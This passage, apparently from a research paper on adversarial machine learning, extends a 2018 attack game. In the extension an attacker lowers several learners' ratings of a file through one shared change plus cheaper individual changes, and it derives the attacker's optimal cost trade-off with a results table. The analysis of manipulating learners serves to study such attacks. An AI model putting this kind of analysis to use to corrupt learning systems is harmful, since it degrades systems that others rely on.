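The 2018 game has no place for an attack that is partly shared and partly individual, but a small extension can include one. Take the earlier example, in which every learner rates a file 8 and the attacker wants a rating of 0. He can now lower all the ratings by a shared change s, and each learner's rating by a further individual change uᵢ. He pays for s once and for each uᵢ separately, so his total cost is

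Σᵢ(8 − s − uᵢ)² + λs² + μΣᵢuᵢ²,

where μ is the weight on individual changes. At his best choice, every learner's rating is

8 / (1 + n/λ + 1/μ).

The table shows what happens as individual changes become cheaper, with λ = 1.

| Individual changes | Rating with one learner | Rating with five learners | Shared part of the change, with five learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 4.00 | 1.33 | 100% |
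| μ = 1 | 2.67 | 1.14 | 83% |
| μ = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 33% |

As μ falls, the attack gets stronger and the number of learners matters less. At μ = 0.1, a learner that assumes it is the only victim expects a rating of 0.67 and gets 0.50, a much smaller error than when individual changes are impossible. But a third of the change is still the same for every learner, and a learner can't identify that third from its own version alone.
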